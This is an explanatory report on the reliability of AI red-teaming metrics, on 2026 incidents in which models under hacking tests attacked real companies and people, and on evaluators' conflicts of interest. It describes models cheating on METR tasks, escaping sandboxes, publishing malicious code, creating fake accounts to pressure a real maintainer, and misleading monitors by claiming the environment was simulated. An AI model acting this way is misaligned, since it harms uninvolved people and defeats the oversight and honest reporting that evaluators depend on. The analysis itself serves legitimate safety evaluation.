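Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each test measures that quantity accurately. They compare red teaming to a medical trial, where a higher survival rate after two years on a new drug would not show that it is better than an old drug whose survival rate was measured after three. Comparing the best of 392 replies with a single reply fails the first condition, however accurate the judge is.

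Using the same judge for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models against which attacks succeed half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, so it reports a success rate of 46%. For the second model, the figures are 90% and 30%, so it reports 60%. A buyer relying on these rates would choose the first model, even though the two are equally vulnerable. Correcting both rates with one shared estimate of the judge's errors doesn't fix this, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it can even rank the models in the wrong order.

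Something like this happened when other researchers tested Claude 2.1. They found that their judges often mistook its unusual way of responding safely for harmful help, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Testers would therefore need to measure the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack, which multiplies the human labelling required. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published jailbreak studies rarely did so.

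A scoring rule can also change a result when everyone agrees about what the model did. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This is a capability score, not an attack success rate, but it illustrates the problem well. Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it used its early submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

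| How METR counted a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. A model that cheats has not done the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure may understate its ability. Leaving those attempts out avoids that problem, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which made the interval very wide. METR considered none of the numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

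METR was unusually helpful in publishing all three figures. If it had published only the first, readers would have seen a credible-looking figure without knowing how much it depended on how cheating was treated.

### Attackers that do not adapt

A score also depends on how hard the attacker tried. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose automated attack. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks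 succeeded in none.

The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge error is unlikely to explain the difference. However, they gave the attackers plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. A defence that fails under those conditions may still stop a casual attacker. Even so, the study is a good reason to distrust any low score from a fixed list of attacks. It should also concern outside firms that have two or three days per model, since adapting an attack to a new defence takes time.

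### Tests that leak

A model can score well on a capability test by remembering questions and answers that got into its training data. In red teaming, such contamination tends to lower the score instead, because developers train their models against known attacks. This need not be dishonest, since developers are meant to fix the weaknesses that testers report.

The usual remedy is to keep the test private. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute that evaluators publish as much as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive datasets and jailbreak details, to prevent misuse and avoid contamination. Outsiders then can't check the questions, as with Scale AI's DualChem. A tester could partly address this by publishing a sample, or by releasing each set of attacks after replacing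 it.

### Attackers and judges from the same family

A model that helps write the attacks and then judges the replies may favour what it helped to produce. A judge could also favour a target model that it is closely related to. Anthropic found slight evidence of such favouritism when it tried its Petri tool with judge models from several companies.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their study has this weakness. Qwen3-30B was the final judge, but it also wrote the prompts for a persuasion-based attack and guided the search in another attack, PAIR. The persuasion attack scored highest of all under Qwen3-30B, at 52.7%, but only 6.7% under the classifier, which could be a sign of bias. PAIR showed the opposite pattern, scoring 21% under Qwen3-30B and 46% under the classifier. The study therefore does not show that sharing a model inflates scores, and any bias may be smaller than the ordinary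 disagreement between judges.

The concern is greater when an attacker uses the judge's verdicts to improve its attacks, because it may learn to exploit the judge's errors without getting any more harmful help from the target. Using a different model for the final verdict is an easy precaution, but it would not catch mistakes that all judges make, which Schwinn and colleagues found to be fairly common.

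### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is hard to correct for because it could bias results in either direction, and no formula like Rogan and Gladen's exists for it. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. But in a simulated hacking exercise, it may behave worse if it concludes that nothing it attacks is real. Both effects could explain parts of Astra's results, in which the model often suspected a test or a simulation.

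METR observed that Sol, too, showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. An improving score could therefore reflect better behavior or better concealment. METR argues that an ordinary test before release is not enough to determine which, and that doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

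### Test goals and real harm

Some of the "harmful" requests in published tests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests mentioned earlier, which were supposed to break the rules of major AI companies. Without any jailbreak, models had complied with between 31% and 52% of them. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. The test counted answers to harmless requests as failures, even though models should answer them.

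Some replies sound dangerous but would not work. StrongREJECT's judge gives these replies little credit, whereas Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to count them as harmful if the model was trying to comply. Either choice is reasonable. A company checking whether its model follows its rules should count the attempt, while a government checking whether the model could help someone make a weapon should care more about whether the instructions are correct. Two careful teams of human judges could therefore give the same model very different scores.

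A success rate also gives every goal the same weight. If a model reveals a discount code in all ten tests that seek one, but reveals nothing in ten tests about nerve agents, the success rate is 50%. The rate would be the same if the model had protected the discount code and revealed information about nerve agents. Separate rates for each type of harm help, but each is based on fewer tests and is therefore less certain.

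### What the scores are still good for

Red teaming is still useful despite these problems. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests meant to find examples of bad behaviour rather than measure how common it is. A confirmed failure is worth fixing whatever the attack's success rate. OpenAI would presumably have repaired ChatGPT Agent just as quickly if CAISI's attack had worked a tenth of the time instead of half. A person should read the transcript or repeat the attack to confirm that the failure is real.

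Repeating the same test can also show whether a model has changed. If the attacks, the number of attempts, the settings and the judge all stay the same, many of the errors will be similar each time and will partly cancel out when the scores are compared. An online shop that runs its test every month can notice that the attack success rate has tripled without knowing the true rate. The comparison is less reliable if the developer has trained the model against the attacks between tests, or if a new version writes in a style that is harder to judge accurately.

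Gray Swan's prompt-injection results for OpenAI are a fairly good example of scores that measure what they claim to. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol, a large enough gap that Astra is probably the more resistant of the two. But these are success rates with up to 15 attempts allowed, so a judge that wrongly marked 1.5% of attempts on Sol as successful, and none on Astra, would be enough to produce the gap. Such an error is less likely in prompt injection than in most red teaming, because a program can often check whether the model carried out the planted instruction.

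## What went wrong when models under outside test reached real systems in 2026?

In 2026, mistakes in setting up tests led AI models to attack companies and people who had nothing to do with the tests. Several of these attacks came from environments that the testing company Irregular had built for AI developers, where the models were not supposed to have internet access. Another series came from a test at UK AISI, which had deliberately switched on internet access.

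### How the Irregular incidents happened

One of Irregular's tests measured whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company steal sensitive data from a database. The model had to explore the company's network, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection, all inside a simulation. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. Irregular says they normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real business, but this time they missed a little-known website with a matching domain name.

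The name did harm only because the simulation's machines could reach the internet. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic, one of its customers, knew that they could, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the data, but the instructions included the simulated target's internal addresses, and most runs stayed there. In a few, the model had trouble reaching that target, found the real company online and attacked it instead.

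The incidents went unnoticed for months. The earliest known one dates from January 2026 and the others from April onwards. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of one of its own tests, which prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had found three incidents by the next. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three victims. It could reach only two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic published its account on 30 July. In August it found a fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR to review, and disclosed it in September.

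| Claude model | Runs | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into the company with the matching name, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
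| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

OpenAI also disclosed a test with Irregular that had gone wrong. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, OpenAI's model had also been told it had no internet access, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model exploited the real site as if it were part of the exercise. This sounds like the Opus 4.7 scenario. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, lists a case involving Meta's Muse Spark among similar incidents. Irregular says the problem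 affected a few customers but doesn't name them, so readers can't tell from its post whether Google, which has also used Irregular, was one of them.

### One issue or several?

Irregular says that all the later disclosures refer to the issue made public on 30 July, and that this issue came from a single test scenario. That fits OpenAI's case but not all of Anthropic's. According to Anthropic, each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Two of Anthropic's incidents did not depend on a company's name. In one, Mythos 5 found a document telling a made-up company's employees to install a software package that did not exist, so it published one under that name. In the other, the research model looked for other targets when it could not reach its own.

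The two accounts are compatible if the "underlying issue" is the open internet connection and the single scenario is the one with the name clash, which Irregular says is its main subject. Irregular also wrote before Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident. Still, its summary could easily mislead a customer, because someone who checked only whether their own tests had included the name-clash scenario would have missed at least two of Anthropic's four incidents.

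SC Media argues that customers need a contractual right to find out, months later, whether their tests ran in an environment that turned out to be faulty. The tester would have to record which version and settings each test used. This seems like a simple precaution, and it would have let Irregular's customers check their own exposure without relying on its summary.

The attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, was a different kind of failure. It began in OpenAI's own evaluation, where the models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched packages for them. Hugging Face later recovered records of roughly 17,600 actions by the agents. Kumari's article groups this attack with the failures in outside tests, but SC Media warns against treating them as the same. Irregular's environments had an open route out that somebody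 could have found by checking the network settings, while OpenAI's environment had a barrier with a flaw that nobody knew about.

### Why sampling failed

Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. It generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which does not give the sample's size.

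Suppose the reviewers had taken a random 1% of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later searched. Six of those runs contained the first three incidents. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the six is

1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 6%

The reviewers would have needed to sample about 11% of the runs, or 15,000 transcripts, for a 50% chance of including at least one of the six bad runs, and about 39% for a 95% chance. Finding one bad run would not have revealed the other incidents. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, so a 1% sample would have contained all three incidents only about once in 250,000 tries. These figures assume that a reviewer would recognise an attack on a real system, which is hard in a hacking test. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Irregular says the trouble usually came late in the run.

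A targeted search works much better than random sampling, though Anthropic's first one missed an incident. In July, the company used an AI agent to find the relevant records quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access that included the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. A random sample of 9.2 million transcripts would have had only about a 13% chance of including any of the seven bad runs.

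A weakness of the second pass is that Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models. Anthropic separately found that some of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The large search did find that incident, which is somewhat reassuring, but it could have missed another with equally persuasive reasoning.

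### The UK AISI test

On 28 July, two days before Anthropic's disclosure, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They traced it to a test of hacking ability and shut down all the runs within an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The activity had begun on 25 July.

The test compared two simulated company networks across 122 runs with seven models. UK AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were common in the field. UK AISI had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and acknowledges that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

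Models acted outside the test's scope in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models never did in their 44 combined runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to get into the simulated network by the intended methods. It then noticed that one simulated machine regularly connected to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and wrongly assumed that an unrelated project there belonged to its target (Infobae, *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real*, 2026). It submitted malicious code to the project. When the project's maintainer objected, the model created fake accounts to vouch for the code. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when its time ran out. Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found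 and used accounts it had left behind.

UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only the vigilance of the people targeted prevented it. Sampling would have worked better here than at Anthropic, because so many of the runs went wrong. Someone who read 12 of the 122 transcripts at random would have had about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one of the ten in which something went wrong.

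### Operator error or model behaviour?

In July Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that people had set up the tests badly and the models had mostly done as they were told. There is a lot of evidence for this: the prompt was wrong about internet access, nobody had listed the permitted targets, and some simulated targets were unreachable. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments. The testers had also switched off the safeguards used in its public products. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of those products, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it had studied closely.

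Irregular makes a similar argument about the name clash. The real website lacked several common protections, so most leading models could break into it easily, and models from different customers did. Irregular concludes that people can learn nothing notable about any one model from the incident. This is fairly convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target because it had the right name and was reachable from the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A clear list of targets might well have prevented the incident.

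Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to blame on the setup. By September Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as fake. Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. When Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to interpret those results as signs of a real system. The evidence was therefore clear enough for the model to interpret correctly when it had no task to finish.

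Anthropic also replayed the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admits that the models' written reasoning did not justify the strong claims it made in July about what they believed.

Anthropic noted in July that its newest, unreleased model had stopped by itself once it realised its target was real. In most replays the model kept attacking, so the earlier outcome may have been luck.

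UK AISI's test provides better evidence that the choice of model matters, because several models faced similar conditions. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. The models may not have had the same mix of networks and prompts, so the comparison is imperfect. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the task had no legitimate solution, which could lead any model to try an illegitimate one. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the model had all the instructions it needed. UK AISI had not told the models that they had no internet access, so such a statement can't explain the behaviour either.

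*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the worst of these runs for UK AISI. In a long task, the software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, applied up to 16 edits, and let the model continue with simulated tools. Each edit added information that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When the researchers stopped and asked it directly, though, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples.

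Five of the six other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause real harm. The size of this mismatch between their answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, Kumari reports. An explicit warning about harm to real people, placed in the model's notes before the attack began, cut that rate to 13%. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers, according to Infobae. Anthropic calls this "momentum", because the model treated the plan as already approved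 in its own progress notes. Momentum may also explain why UK AISI's 16 edits had so little effect, since they came when the malicious code was nearly ready to submit. A clear limit at the start therefore works far better than evidence that turns up later.

All of these replays were simulations, so a model that treated its surroundings as fake was correct, which makes the results a less reliable guide to real behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that somebody was testing its alignment. The researchers still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use.

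The Irregular incidents could not have happened without operator error, because the models had no other way out, and UK AISI could have prevented its own by restricting internet access. Operator error seems almost enough to explain the name clash, but not the fake accounts or the malicious package. Anthropic and UK AISI each had a stake in the failure they were investigating, since a developer would rather blame the test and a tester would rather blame the model. Anthropic's revised view is more credible than its first because it goes against the company's interest.

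It is less clear why Mythos 5 behaved this way. Anthropic suspects flawed training tasks that a model can solve only, or most easily, by cheating. To test the idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks of this kind. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems, which it had not done to that degree before the training. But when Anthropic searched its real training records, it found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

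Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulation of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In November Anthropic published Siren, a test with routine tasks and deliberately weakened sandboxes. Mythos 5 misused forbidden resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 in 0.6–1.6%, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). By then Anthropic was testing for such behaviour, so some of the improvement could come from models recognising the tests.

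### What the testers and developers changed

Irregular disabled the scenario with the name clash, reviewed its logs and made sure the victims had been told. It is having people review more of what models do during tests and has set up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. It also plans to recheck fictional names before every run, since somebody could register a matching domain at any time. It has promised a white paper on safe testing, which will cover when models should have internet access.

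Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and by 31 August had restarted them under new conditions. Anthropic asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to these:

| Condition | What the tester should do | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Use a hardened sandbox without internet access by default; allow only a connection to the model; keep access keys outside; verify the setup before each evaluation | Irregular's open connection |
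| Escape test | Have the model look for holes in the sandbox and then try to get out, under close human supervision and without internet access | Breakouts like the one at OpenAI |
| Solvable task | Confirm that the challenge has a solution | Unreachable targets, which lead models to look elsewhere |
| Explicit scope | List the permitted targets, actions and network limits in every prompt | Prompts that never said what was off limits |
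| Live monitoring | Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic; alert a person and end the run if it leaves the scope | Intrusions that went unnoticed for months |

Under the condition on scope, testers should write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to think everything it sees is fake. In the Siren test, too, spelling out the rules reduced attempts to break them.

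Live monitoring is probably the hardest condition to meet. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can be misled by it, as Anthropic's monitors were in the Mythos 5 case. Network rules are more dependable, because a program that blocks every unlisted address does so no matter how the model justifies the connection. In Anthropic's replays, its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents.

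The conditions also have drawbacks. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers use it, so a sealed test could underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic allows exceptions, but first wants to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. The escape test also takes time. Anthropic suggests doing it at length before any evaluation starts, which would be difficult in a job that lasts only two or three days.

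Anthropic has also added a hacking exercise to its own pre-release tests that can only be solved by going out of bounds. The Mythos 5.2 system card has a section on whether the model tends to publish harmful content to public package registries, according to the contents list in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and made three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during the run, and a review of how it designs tests. Staff must now justify internet access for each test. AISI had resumed most of its work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month, AISI (2026) stated the principle behind these changes, which is that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

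METR is independently investigating all four Anthropic incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can give METR confidential information. UK AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review. METR also runs tests of this kind, and it reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own evaluations (METR, 2026).

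METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by the end of November. It published two other reviews of Anthropic that autumn, which are easy to confuse with its investigation of the incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own report. A longer METR study, published on 5 November, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic has released the full transcript of only one incident, the malicious package, so for the other three the public still depends on Anthropic's description of what its models did.

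## How independent are the testers of the companies they test?

Most outside testers depend on the companies they test, whether for fees, access, investment or future jobs. METR, for example, can investigate Anthropic only as long as Anthropic gives it access. This dependence is a conflict of interest if it gives the tester a reason to prefer one result to another. Many people with conflicts report honestly, so a conflict does not prove that a result is biased.

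The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes a minimum standard for evaluators who work inside an AI developer. Under this standard, the developer should not own or govern these evaluators or do other significant business with them, and the evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings. These conditions still allow an ordinary fee, free use of the developer's models or a later job offer. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Transluce is also one of OpenAI's current assessors.

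### Fees and repeat business

OpenAI says its payments to outside assessors never depend on the results. That protects the current fee, but an assessor could still lose future work over a harsh report. Suppose a testing firm earns $1 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that customer from 10% to 30%. The report would cost the firm $200,000 a year in expected revenue, even though the fee for the report was fixed in advance.

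Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new laws on AI evaluators, told CalMatters that evaluators were telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". She did not name the evaluators or give an example of something they had left out, so her account is better evidence that this pressure exists than that it has had any particular effect.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares paid AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. AI developers can do something similar, because they choose most of their outside testers and decide which results go into a system card. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

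A tester that accepts no fees may still want to keep its access to a developer's models. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it model access and free tokens, the units of text by which they normally charge for use. METR says it uses these for its other research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes, its founder, has acknowledged that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave this arrangement as an example. Several developers provide the free access even when METR is not evaluating them, and they could withdraw it.

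FAR.AI, the research organisation that tests models already on sale, also does paid work for developers. In *We are committed to transparency*, it promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting work with for-profit developers and to make clear which research was paid for. It also keeps the right to publish insights that reveal nothing confidential, and has turned down contracts that would have restricted its rights. The revenue figure is especially useful because a tester that gets 5% of its income from developers can afford to lose their business much more easily than one that gets 80%.

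### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

A developer that owns a tester can control it directly, without threatening to end a contract. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, which began as an open-source project. Promptfoo became a company in 2024 and later added a paid platform for businesses to test their AI applications for problems such as prompt injection and data leaks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo's tools.

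OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that create and run AI agents, and to continue developing the open-source project. It also pledged to keep the project's existing licence, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Promptfoo told its users that it would keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models".

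OpenAI seems to have kept the promise about the licence so far, since the program is still free and open. It is harder to say what would break the promise about rival models, because OpenAI could support Claude but do so more slowly or less well than GPT. It could also reserve the best new tests for Frontier's customers without changing the open licence.

Promptfoo's licence gives users some protection, because outsiders who disliked OpenAI's direction could copy the code and develop their own version. They would not have Promptfoo's staff or anything OpenAI had built only for Frontier. A business that only wants to compare GPT with Claude can take the easier step of replacing the default judge, which is an OpenAI model, and reading some of the transcripts.

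OpenAI owns Promptfoo, so under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions Promptfoo's staff could not serve as embedded evaluators of any developer. Most businesses use Promptfoo to test their own products, where OpenAI's ownership matters less. It becomes a problem when they use the results to choose a supplier and OpenAI is one of the candidates.

### Who has a stake in Goodfire?

Goodfire, another of the four outside assessors that OpenAI named in November, has ties to two competing developers. It specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. In April 2025 Anthropic joined Goodfire's $50 million funding round, Anthropic's first direct investment in another company, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025). Goodfire had already received seed money from the Anthology Fund, which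 Menlo runs jointly with Anthropic.

Anthropic invested $1 million directly in Goodfire, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese article that draws on reporting by The Information. This was 2% of the funding round, so it must have bought less than 2% of the company. Goodfire's next round, in February 2026, valued it at $1.25 billion. Unless Anthropic had bought more shares, its direct stake was then worth less than $25 million, a small sum for a company preparing what could be the largest stock-market flotation ever.

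It is not publicly known whether Anthropic still has its Goodfire shares. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) does not name Anthropic among the investors in the February round, but the list ends with "and others", and an investor can keep its old shares without buying new ones. It is also unclear how much of the Anthology Fund's stake belongs to Anthropic. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An investor with a board seat or a right to internal information could matter much more than the size of its stake suggests.

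OpenAI's own interest in Goodfire seems like a bigger problem. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand its security breaches, and that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. They did not reach a deal. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

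If OpenAI made another offer, Goodfire's owners could therefore gain billions of dollars from a company Goodfire is now assessing. Even without an offer, they have reason to want OpenAI as a satisfied customer. Anthropic's stake gives Goodfire a possible reason to be hard on OpenAI, but that stake is far smaller than what the owners could gain from OpenAI.

### Selling defences as well as tests

A tester that also sells protection may have a reason to find more failures. Gray Swan sells both an automated attacker and a filter that blocks attacks. When its public tracker shows that attackers nearly always break a particular model, businesses using that model become potential customers for the filter. But the companies that developed the models are also Gray Swan's customers, which gives it a reason to be lenient, and the two incentives may not cancel out.

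Gray Swan replies that it funds and controls the tracker itself. This answers the concern about developers' influence but not the one about Gray Swan selling filters. Transcripts would help more, because a customer who can replay an attack does not have to trust the seller's motives. Red Hat has had a similar mix of products since it bought Chatterbox Labs.

A tester that helps repair a model may later have to judge its own work. ITPro reports that Goodfire's researchers will monitor training runs at OpenAI, debug unwanted behaviour and help improve alignment, and that their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but if Goodfire later reported that a model was well aligned, it would partly be judging its own repairs.

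Apollo Research has a less obvious conflict. It is assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against the company, and a separate arm of Apollo builds products that monitor AI coding agents. If Apollo found OpenAI's monitoring inadequate, it might also be identifying demand for its own products. But Apollo's expertise in monitoring is also an excellent reason to choose it, and barring testers from selling related products would exclude many of the people who understand the subject.

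### Staff who move between testers and developers

AI evaluation is a small field, and many of its specialists developed their skills at the companies they now test. The most detailed criticism of these ties comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, who published two articles on them in late 2026. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Hedley was OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and later worked for a charity that funds AI safety. Guidelight discloses this history on its website.

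Bak-Coleman's second article has cases that concern particular tests:

| Person | Tie to the developer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed METR evaluator | Was discussing a job with Anthropic | METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic |
| Tom Cunningham | Had left OpenAI to join METR | METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI |
| Luke Hewitt | Had consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to GPT-4o's system card | A Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o |

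The job talks are the most troubling case because Anthropic could still decide whether to hire the evaluator. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks. In the same report, METR answered "No" to a standard question about whether any evaluator also worked for the developer. The answer was correct, but the question was too narrow, which is a weakness of the AEF-1 standard it comes from.

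The other two cases depend more on how long a past job should count. Bak-Coleman says Cunningham's time at OpenAI does not appear in the checklist that accompanied the Frontier Risk Report. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months, and evaluators could easily adopt a similar rule. Readers could then decide whether the connection mattered.

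A former employee may also be unusually critical. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired publicly attacked its terms for embedded assessors, in statements that thezvi quotes. Former employees may know the company well enough to see problems that a newcomer would miss. The prospect of a future job at the developer seems more worrying than a past job there, because the developer still has something to offer the tester.

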